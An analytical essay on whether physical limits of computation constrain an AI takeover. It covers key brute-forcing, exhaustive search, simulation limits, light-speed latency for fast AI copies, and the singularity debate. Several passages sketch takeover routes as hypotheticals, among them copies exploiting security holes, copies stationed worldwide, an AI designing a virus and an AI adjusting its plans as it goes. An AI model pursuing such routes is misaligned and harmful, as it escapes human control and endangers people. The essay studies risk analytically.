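Banks, governments and AI companies protect their data with ciphers, which scramble it according to a secret key. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible keys. An AI that could try them all could read anything the cipher protects.

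Bremermann's limit does not forbid this. A computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 8 × 10^74 bits per second. If testing a key takes only one bit of processing, trying every key takes

(1.2 × 10^77) ÷ (8 × 10^74) = 150 seconds

or two and a half minutes. The computer would have to test keys in parallel, because Gorelik's limit of 10^43 bits per second for a serial processor would stretch the search to more than 10^26 years. Key search suits parallel machines well, since no trial depends on the result of another. A 512-bit key would keep even the Earth-mass computer busy for about 5 × 10^71 years.

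The Landauer limit is much stricter. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, could power about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second at room temperature. At one erasure per key, the search would take 9 × 10^29 seconds, or about 3 × 10^22 years, which is about two trillion times the age of the universe. An AI that wanted the key within a year would need about 22 orders of magnitude more power than the Sun produces.

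*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) makes a similar argument about a computer at 3.2 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space. A year of the Sun's output would let it run a 187-bit counter through all its values, with no energy left to test any of them as keys. The energy of a typical supernova, excluding neutrinos, would be enough for a 219-bit counter. Radiating away the Sun's output at 3.2 kelvin would take a spherical radiator a quarter of a light year in radius.

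Assuming one erasure per key is generous to the attacker. Adam Goucher, writing to a cryptography mailing list, estimated that all the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^30 hashes per second at the Landauer limit, which implies roughly 30 million erasures per hash. A hash is a fixed-length value computed from some data, and computing one takes about as much work as testing a key.

Physical limits give shorter keys less protection. At Goucher's rate, trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 years. Coding Horror's *Brute Force Key Attacks Are for Dummies* repeats a popular illustration in which computers the size of sand grains cover the Earth a metre deep, and each tests a key in the time light takes to cross it. They would supposedly need 1,000 years on average to find a 128-bit key, but with grains a millimetre across, the average is closer to 1,000 seconds.

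Trying every 256-bit key would take an Earth's mass of Lloyd's ordinary matter about 60,000 years at 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, even if one operation could test a key. This speed limit also applies to reversible computers, which might need far less energy for the search than computers that erase bits. Schneier's conclusion that brute force would not work on 256-bit keys until someone built computers "from something other than matter" is too strong, because his argument assumes that computers erase bits. May (1996) made this point to a correspondent who had calculated that the search would take the energy of 509 million supernovae, although May was among those who doubted that anyone could build a reversible computer.

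A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can find one item among N in about √N steps, which reduces 2^256 trials to 2^128 steps, or about 3 × 10^38. But the steps must run in sequence. At a billion per second, which is fast for a step that runs the whole cipher, one machine would take about 10^22 years. Dividing the search among M machines shortens it only by a factor of √M, so finishing in a year would take about 10^44 machines. An AI in a takeover story therefore could not, in practice, guess a 256-bit key on any of these machines, though only the irreversible one runs into the Landauer limit.

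An attacker can often avoid the search. Schneier points out that many public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely, depend on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In 1977 Ron Rivest, who co-invented one of these systems, said that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team factored a 129-digit number in about eight months, using the idle time of 1,600 computers. A large quantum computer could factor much longer numbers.

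Real intruders mostly steal passwords, trick employees or exploit mistakes in software rather than breaking the encryption itself. A flawless cipher doesn't help if the intruder controls the computer that holds the key. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system of the kind that gives users powers they shouldn't have. Karnofsky's copies also get into computers through security holes, so his story doesn't change if 256-bit keys are impossible to guess.

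### Searching every possibility

Key guessing is the purest case of exhaustive search, in which a computer examines every possible answer. Bremermann worked out in 1962 how far such a search could go. He multiplied his limit per gram by the mass of the Earth in grams and by its age in seconds:

(2 × 10^47) × (6 × 10^27) × (3 × 10^17) ≈ 4 × 10^92

He rounded this to 10^93 bits, the most that a computer the size of the Earth could have processed since the planet formed. Problems that need more than this became known as transcomputational.

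Ordinary-looking problems easily exceed the 10^93 limit. A panel of 309 on–off switches has more settings than that, and so does a set of 93 dials with 11 positions each. Raising the limit would hardly help, since every extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times larger than the Earth could handle only 20 more switches than an Earth-sized one.

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), thought this mattered a great deal for anyone trying to understand or control a complex system. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller must have at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. According to *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018), Ashby extended Bremermann's calculation to the whole universe and wrote that "Everything material stops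 at 10^100". His example was a 20-by-20 square of lamps, which has about 10^120 possible on-off patterns.

Later writers used such numbers to argue that strict control of people is impossible. One calculation assumed 100 possible states for each of 30 pupils in a classroom, which gives the class 10^60 possible states. Ranulph Glanville assumed a billion states per brain and got 10^270, far more than any teacher or computer could work through. The same reasoning would seem to rule out strict control of humanity by an AI.

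Fischer shows that controlling a system doesn't require going through all its possible states. Someone at a row of eight light switches can control the lights without trying all 256 combinations. A computer screen has far more possible pictures than Ashby's lamps have combinations, yet a laptop controls every pixel 60 times a second. Expert players solve a Rubik's cube in well under 100 moves, while going through every arrangement at one turn per second would take many times the age of the universe. A controller has to match the state a system is in, and can ignore nearly all the states it might have been in. Fischer still objects to strict control of people, but on ethical grounds.

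Computers can do well at a transcomputational problem, and chess is the best-known example. Bremermann quotes an estimate of 10^120 possible sequences of moves, which is 10^27 times his limit for the Earth. Chess programs nevertheless beat every human player. They look ahead along promising lines, drop a move once they find a reply that refutes it, and estimate who is winning without playing to the end. Even perfect play need not involve 10^120 steps, because many sequences lead to the same position and there are fewer than 10^50 positions. Genewein and colleagues note that in almost every field, including chess, brute-force search fails beyond toy problems, and they credit progress to better ways of searching.

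*Bremermann's limit*, an index to Ashby's journal, summarises a 1965 note in which he restated the limit by saying that selecting one option is physically impossible if there are more than 10^(10^47) to choose from. This limit is far higher than 10^93 because a good question can eliminate half the options at once. Picking one item out of N then takes only log₂ N answers, as in twenty questions, and 256 such questions would be enough to find a 256-bit key. A good cipher prevents this by making a guess with 255 correct bits look as wrong as a random one.

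For most of what an AI would need to design, a partly successful attempt helps in finding a better one. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, but a chemist can learn from a mediocre one how to make a better one. Bremermann himself used evolution as an example, supposing that an organism has 10,000 genes, each with two versions, which gives about 10^3000 combinations. Life on Earth can have tried only a tiny fraction of them, yet it produced human brains. So although physics rules out testing every possible genome, that limit doesn't rule out a story in which an AI designs a virus, as Sable does.

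Better methods can also fail. Bremermann tried to imitate evolution on a computer and found that it often got stuck at a point where no single change helped, but several at once would. When he combined different partial solutions, in imitation of sexual reproduction, the method solved problems with four variables in seconds but stalled at eight. He concluded that computing power alone would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities: "We must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks". His limit does not show which problems have such tricks, so it gives no reason to think that the steps in a takeover lack them.

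### Simulating people, economies and the weather

An AI that could simulate the world exactly would know in advance how every person would respond to every plan. Genewein and colleagues treat the physical limits on computing and the limits on knowledge as separate obstacles for a superintelligence, and a bigger computer removes only the first.

Computing power does rule out some simulations. A person contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, and programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of around 10^-15 seconds. At only 100 FLOP per atom per step, following one person in real time takes

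(7 × 10^27) × 10^15 × 100 = 7 × 10^44 FLOP per second

At the Landauer limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, this simulation of one person would use about 2 × 10^25 watts, or 6 per cent of the Sun's output. The Sun's whole output could power 16 such simulations.

Even that would not be exact, because the program treats atoms as small balls that push and pull on one another. To describe n quantum particles with two states each, a conventional computer must store up to 2^n numbers, which passes Bremermann's 10^93 at 309 particles. A quantum computer could represent them with about 309 qubits, so here too the limit depends on the type of machine. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* argues that a simulation detailed enough to reveal unknown properties of matter generally runs slower than the matter itself, so an AI trying to discover new materials or devices may do better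 to run the experiment.

A much coarser model might be enough to predict what people do. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, simulating 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second. That would require about 800 gigawatts on today's chips, or under 300 kilowatts at the Landauer limit, so the physical limits of computation do not rule out a rough simulation of everyone alive. But reproducing a particular person is harder than matching a brain's abilities, because the simulator would also need that person's memories and habits, and nobody knows how to read the connection strengths out of a living brain.

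Ashby gave a general argument that computing power can't replace this missing information. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, he defines intelligence as the ability to select appropriately, and argues that a selector can beat chance only by using information it has received and processed. A machine with unlimited processing power but no data on its target would therefore do no better than guessing.

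The weather shows how quickly small gaps in the data can spoil a forecast. Suppose that an error in the measured state of the atmosphere doubles every two days. If the initial error is e and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, it lasts for

2 × log₂(E/e) days

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times more precise extend the forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or 6.6 days. A computer ten times faster adds nothing if the forecast already finishes in time to be useful. In the real atmosphere, the gain from better measurements is smaller than this formula gives, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large storms. Economies are also hard to forecast because people change their plans when they learn of a forecast.

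*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* uses limits like these to argue that world domination is hard to secure. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as an effective answer to every possible move by opponents. Prediction often becomes exponentially harder as the situation grows, so more computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. If looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by ten, an AI with a thousand times its rivals' computing power can look only three moves further ahead. An AI would therefore need an overwhelming lead to be certain of winning.

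The limits on simulation are a good argument against a guaranteed takeover. But an AI willing to take risks could act with much less certainty, as human conquerors have. Its opponents cannot foresee the future either, and a plan can leave room for corrections. Fischer reports that Glanville compared one kind of control to skiing, where the skier stays upright by reacting to each bump. A takeover story needs to be rewritten if everything in it depends on one long, exact prediction, but the limits on simulation don't rule out a story in which the AI keeps watching and adjusting.

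### One fast mind or many copies

Sandberg expects minds that exist as software to act on timescales set only by the computers that run them. But the signals between those computers can't go faster than light, and to a fast enough mind the Earth is very large. The far side of the planet is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach it. To a mind that runs a million times faster than a human, this is

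0.067 × 10^6 = 67,000 seconds

or about 18 hours. An answer takes as long to come back, so the mind waits a day and a half for a reply to a simple question. Light in optical fibre travels about a third slower, which makes the wait more than two days.

The time signals take to cross the planet cancels the advantage of fast hardware for a single mind spread across it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* attributes the human reaction time of about 100 milliseconds to the size of the brain and the speed of nerve signals. Light needs 133 milliseconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. A planet-sized mind that had to consult all its parts before each decision would therefore react slightly more slowly than a person.

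A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human has to be small. In the 250-layer design that Dean describes, a signal crosses the machine once per layer, so a machine producing ten million words per second can be at most 12 centimetres across. It would also need as much power as a million minds running at human speed. On today's chips, that much power would vaporise a machine so small, but at the Landauer limit the machine would need only about 30 watts. Physics therefore permits such a mind, but only on hardware far more efficient than anyone can make.

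An AI with interests in distant places could station copies of itself around the world in advance. Each copy would react to local events at full speed, without waiting for instructions, and report them to the others. Copies with the same training could also predict fairly well what the others would decide.

Very fast AI copies running on different machines are hard to keep in agreement. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* cites two theorems about computers that share data over a network. Under the CAP theorem, when a network failure cuts some machines off from the rest, they must either stop answering some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. Under the other theorem, if messages can take arbitrarily long, the failure of even one machine can leave the rest with no guarantee of ever reaching a joint decision. Engineers usually handle both problems by waiting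 for the failure to clear. The AI copies can wait too, but each may meanwhile do days' worth of thinking that the others don't know about.

Distance also restricts how much hardware can help with an urgent decision. An AI that has to respond within a millisecond can consult only computers within 150 kilometres, because the question and the answer both have to travel. A rival with a smaller machine closer to the event might beat it. The delay hardly matters against people, who take a good fraction of a second to react.

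The published stories don't depend on a unified mind at such speeds. The copies in *AI 2027* think 50 times faster than people, so a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to them to take three seconds. For Amodei's copies, at 100 times human speed, it would seem to take seven seconds. Even at the 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, it would seem to take 11 minutes, less time than most people take to answer an email.

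## Do the limits tell us anything about near-term risk?

People who argue about AI risk draw different conclusions from the physical limits. Some find them reassuring because they mean that nothing can grow forever. Some see a warning in how far the human brain falls below them. Others think we can't learn anything from the limits about what AI will be able to do in the next decade or two.

### Limits as reassurance

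Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives six reasons to doubt that AI will run away from us. By running away he means that a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially, until it is orders of magnitude above ours. One of his reasons concerns limits:

1. Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the uncertainty principle, limit any thinking machine.
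2. Intelligence may have further limits that come from its own complexity.
3. These limits are not necessarily far above human intelligence.
4. Machine intelligence may therefore run into them, whether it grows quickly or slowly.

The argument uses physics only in its first step, and Walsh concedes that the limits on an electronic or quantum machine are probably much higher than those on a brain. He also predicted in 2016 that AI would become superhuman in 30 or 40 years.

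The conclusion depends more on the limits in the second step. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships in a human social group. It comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Nobody could have derived this limit from Planck's constant, so there may well be others like it. But if the limit rises with brain size, it offers little reassurance about a machine whose owner can enlarge it.

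In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the blogger reggieraye relies more heavily on physics, and imagines a superintelligence that tries to build the best computer in the universe and runs into all four physical limits. The limits would matter for that computer, but an AI could take over with a far worse one. Amodei's account requires the most computing of those compared earlier, and its copies need about a ten-billionth of the operations per second that physics allows one kilogram of ordinary matter.

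Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to all six of Walsh's arguments. He accepts that physical limits exist, having described many of the same ones in earlier work, but answers that they may be too far away to matter in practice. If AI stopped improving at a million times human ability, for example, people would still have witnessed an intelligence explosion. He adds that physical constants might change over time, so that a limit could recede faster than an AI approached it. Physicists have not confirmed any such change, but his argument about distance doesn't depend on it.

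Walsh and Yampolskiy both say only where the limits *may* lie. Calculations of the physical limits on computing support Yampolskiy. Limits on intelligence itself can usually be calculated only for narrow tasks. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which a computer has solved, so no future machine can play it better.

### The room above the brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that physics limits machines and reaches a much less comfortable conclusion:

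1. Physics limits how fast and how intelligent a machine can be, so neither can grow to infinity.
2. Human thinking is unlikely to be close to those limits.
3. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself, which can do the same in turn.
4. Speed and intelligence might therefore go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

The second premise is secure for speed, since transistors switch about ten million times as often as neurons fire. For intelligence, Chalmers relies on his judgement that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. That seems reasonable, since engineers aren't limited to the size of a skull or the energy a body gets from food.

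The third premise requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could be false even if physics imposed no limits.

Chalmers also asks which abilities would grow. An AI might become far better at programming without becoming better at science, warfare or taking over the world. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make an intelligence explosion interesting, but calls the strength of the connection an open question. The answer matters a great deal for takeover risk, because an AI that could only write better AI software would be poorly equipped to take over.

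Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to takeover more directly. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that human brains are far from the physical limits and that machines could get near them. Besides thinking faster, such machines would never need sleep and could trade experiences with copies of themselves. They claim that even a narrow lead may be enough, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered.

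The last step of their argument relies on history rather than physics, and that history is less simple than they suggest. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, so the conquest doesn't show what better technology and planning can do alone. An AI might also find allies, but how high the physical limits are doesn't affect whether it would.

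### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Even if physics allows machines far better than people, it doesn't follow that anyone will build them unless we also assume that technology tends to advance as far as physics allows. Aircraft are a good test of that assumption.

No aircraft can fly faster than light, which travels at 3 × 10^8 metres per second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so the margin is

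log₁₀(3 × 10^8 ÷ 250) ≈ 6.1

or about six orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues allow the same distance between today's chips and the Landauer limit.

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at roughly 50 km/h. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900 km/h, an 18-fold increase in 55 years. Another 55 years of growth at that rate would have brought airliners to about 16,000 km/h by 2013, but they still fly at about the speed of the 707, for reasons unrelated to the speed of light. Concorde carried passengers more than twice as fast from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

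A large margin is therefore not enough to predict progress. Aviation is a counterexample to the premise that technology always advances until it reaches physical limits, whether or not aviation resembles AI. Improvement has lasted much longer in computing, where computation per dollar has grown by about half each year for six decades. To predict what AI will do, a forecaster has to know how much the next improvement will cost and who will pay for it.

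The history of aircraft is not very reassuring either. Airliner speeds stopped rising at about eight times the speed of a swift, one of the fastest birds in level flight. AI could likewise stop improving far below every physical limit and still be much better than people at the skills that would decide a takeover.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws the same distinction between what is possible and what is likely. He writes that it is "not enough to show that sustained periods of hyperfast growth are physically possible". He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it will then keep accelerating until it exceeds us by orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

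Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. As with airliners, the slowdown came long before any physical limit.

He expects something similar in AI because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In chipmaking, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry devoted far more people and money to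 it. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* adds that AI progress depends on improvements in search, computation, storage and other components, and that any one of them could hold back the rest.

The chipmaking example is less favourable to Thorstad than it looks. A doubling every two years gives 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up that pace required 18 times the research effort by the end, so on average the effort had to grow with each doubling by a factor of

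18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

or 14 per cent. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that each doubling of chip capacity lets a company run twice as many of them. The research effort then grows by 100 per cent per doubling, while keeping up the old pace requires only 14. Progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find.

This calculation assumes that AI systems can do all the work, that doubling their number doubles the research they do, and that no bottleneck slows them. Thorstad could reasonably doubt all of these assumptions. But ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself show that growth will slow.

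If returns diminish steeply enough, growth can stop. In Walsh's example, each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence. Chalmers considers a gain of 10 per cent followed by gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, which compound to only 21 per cent. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he thinks small differences in design ability can matter enormously. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

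Yampolskiy answers Walsh with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking although their sum has no upper limit. He is right that diminishing returns don't guarantee a ceiling. But the sum grows very slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10^43 to pass 100. Even if every generation of AI took a day to build, progress that followed a series like this would not be what people call an explosion.

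*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, replies to recent critics by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The distinction matters here because Thorstad criticizes the claim that growth will continue over several orders of magnitude, while Karnofsky's takeover argument doesn't depend on AI being more capable than a person. Thorstad could therefore be entirely right about growth without refuting Karnofsky's argument.

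### From computation to ability

The physical limits cap computation, but a takeover depends on what AI systems can do with it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubts that more computation necessarily means more intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If someone speeds up the computer running that world, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, and the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems slower. An outsider sees them live faster but make the same decisions. If the extra computation is used to add inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals make a decision and how intelligent it is.

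Some tasks also have a best possible solution. No computer, however fast, can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Hutter measures intelligence by averaging how well an agent achieves its goals in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. This measure has a maximum, and he considers whether people might already be close to it: "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

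Even if Hutter's doubts are justified, AI could still be dangerous without being incomprehensibly intelligent. He suggests that when everyone is close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. He also describes an expansion in which computers become more numerous but no more efficient. People would have to compete with them for resources, and he expects people to lose.

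Commenters on *Rebooting the singularity* disagreed about whether more copies of an AI mean more research. A critic argued that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because the systems are identical and bring no new ideas or training. A co-author replied that copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, would start out the same but could retrain and develop their own ideas. A company that kept hiring other people instead would have to accept less talented ones. The critic agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots.

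Starting from physics was meant to avoid comparisons with humans, and it does when the question is only how many operations a machine can perform. But to estimate what 10^21 FLOP per second could achieve, people usually divide by 10^15, a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed, and call the result a million minds. The claim that a million such minds could run a laboratory or defeat an army is then based on experience with human organisations.

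The brain is still a better basis for comparison than the steam engine, because it proves that physics allows human-level thought. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, some program could produce such thought with 10^15 FLOP per second. But one example cannot show how ability changes with computation, so we don't know whether a mind with a thousand times as much computation would be a far better scientist or only a faster one.

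Walsh argues that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, and Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Both comparisons suggest that a mind's organisation matters as well as its speed. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. He also points out that an Intel 286, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster, so more speed alone can make some tasks possible.

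Measurements of AI systems are more direct evidence, but they don't settle the matter either. Genewein, Hutter and colleagues note that performance has often improved predictably with more computation. However, they think that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, ability could grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. Linear growth would give people much longer to react than exponential growth would.

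### Whether the limits are silent

If nobody can convert operations into abilities, the physical limits might seem irrelevant to the near future:

1. The limits cap how much a machine can compute, but do not determine what it can do with that computation.
2. Near-term risk depends on what machines can do.
3. The limits therefore reveal nothing about near-term risk.

Genewein and colleagues warn that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible, which is consistent with the first step, but they don't draw the conclusion in the third.

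For many questions the conclusion is nevertheless right. Suppose that physicists had made a mistake, and the speed limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter were a billion times lower than they thought. Every takeover account compared earlier would still fit within it. The Landauer limit is much closer, but the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware has been growing by 40 per cent a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by

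1.4^10 ≈ 29

which is about 1.5 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude that remain. Unless a takeoff greatly accelerates chip design, the Landauer limit won't be what prevents a takeover in the next ten years.

Genewein and colleagues' table of physical limits also includes obstacles that could matter much sooner. Slow experiments, slow construction and incomplete information already hold people back, and an AI would face them from the start.

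But the third step goes too far, because we can use the physical limits to rule out one reassuring idea, that physics stops machines at the human level. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thought at that power. None of the four limits prevents engineers from running a second mind alongside the first, making one mind faster or giving it more memory. Cannell believes that the brain is close to the efficiency limit for conventional computers, but still expects AI to surpass people. Genewein and colleagues also consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together.

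### How much this should change anyone's mind

How far refuting this idea should raise someone's estimate of takeover risk depends on how much they believed it. Let q be the probability they gave to the idea that physics stops AI at the human level. Let s be their probability of a takeover if the idea is true, and r their probability if it is false. Their overall probability was then

q × s + (1 − q) × r

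and once they reject the idea, it becomes r. The value of s need not be zero, because enough human-level AI systems working together might be able to take over.

In an invented example, s is 4 per cent and r is 10 per cent. Someone who thought there was an even chance that physics stops AI at the human level would put the overall risk at 7 per cent, and learning about the limits should raise that to 10 per cent. Someone who gave the idea only a 1 per cent chance would go from 9.94 per cent to 10 per cent, a negligible change.

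Most people who study the question are in the second position or have already rejected the idea. Walsh expects superhuman AI and Thorstad grants that AI may approach the human level, so neither relies on a physical barrier at the human level. They doubt how fast AI would improve, and the limits do little to resolve that. Someone who expects governments to keep AI under control has no reason to change their estimate either. The fact matters most to readers who have heard that chips are close to the limits of physics and concluded that AI progress must be nearly over.

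People who think a takeover is likely mainly because the physical limits are so high may also need to lower their estimates. High limits make a takeover possible but aren't evidence that it will happen. A high estimate should rest on other evidence, such as how quickly AI is improving and whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

### Probability and stakes

How high the limits are has a much larger effect on estimates of how much could be lost in a takeover. Chalmers writes that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, people need to think hard about the form it will take. His reasoning depends on how much is at stake, so it can hold even when the probability is low.

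The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to put a number on the stakes in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the supercluster of galaxies around us contains 10^13 stars, that the energy of each could support 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10^38 potential lives. A disaster that prevented settlement forever would mean losing far more, so Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise future welfare should care more about avoiding such disasters than about developing technology quickly.

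The computing power of a star affects the size of the loss in this argument, but not its likelihood:

expected loss = probability of the disaster × lives lost

If each star could support ten orders of magnitude less computation, the figure of 10^38 would fall to 10^28. The probability that an AI takes over in the next twenty years would stay the same, because no AI will be drawing on whole galaxies by then.

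Not everyone accepts Bostrom's way of counting. Someone who cares only about people alive today would put the loss at no more than about 8 billion lives, however much a star can compute. Someone who doubts that simulated people would have experiences might also ignore most of the 10^38 lives. The numbers are also so large that the expected loss looks overwhelming whether the danger is likely or almost impossible. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a single century's potential lives gives an expected loss of 10^26 lives.

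These calculations influence charitable giving. According to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis has helped shift donations from causes such as global health towards preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI. Bostrom's numbers estimate only the size of the loss, so a donor who makes that choice because of them still needs separate evidence that the donation would make the loss less likely.
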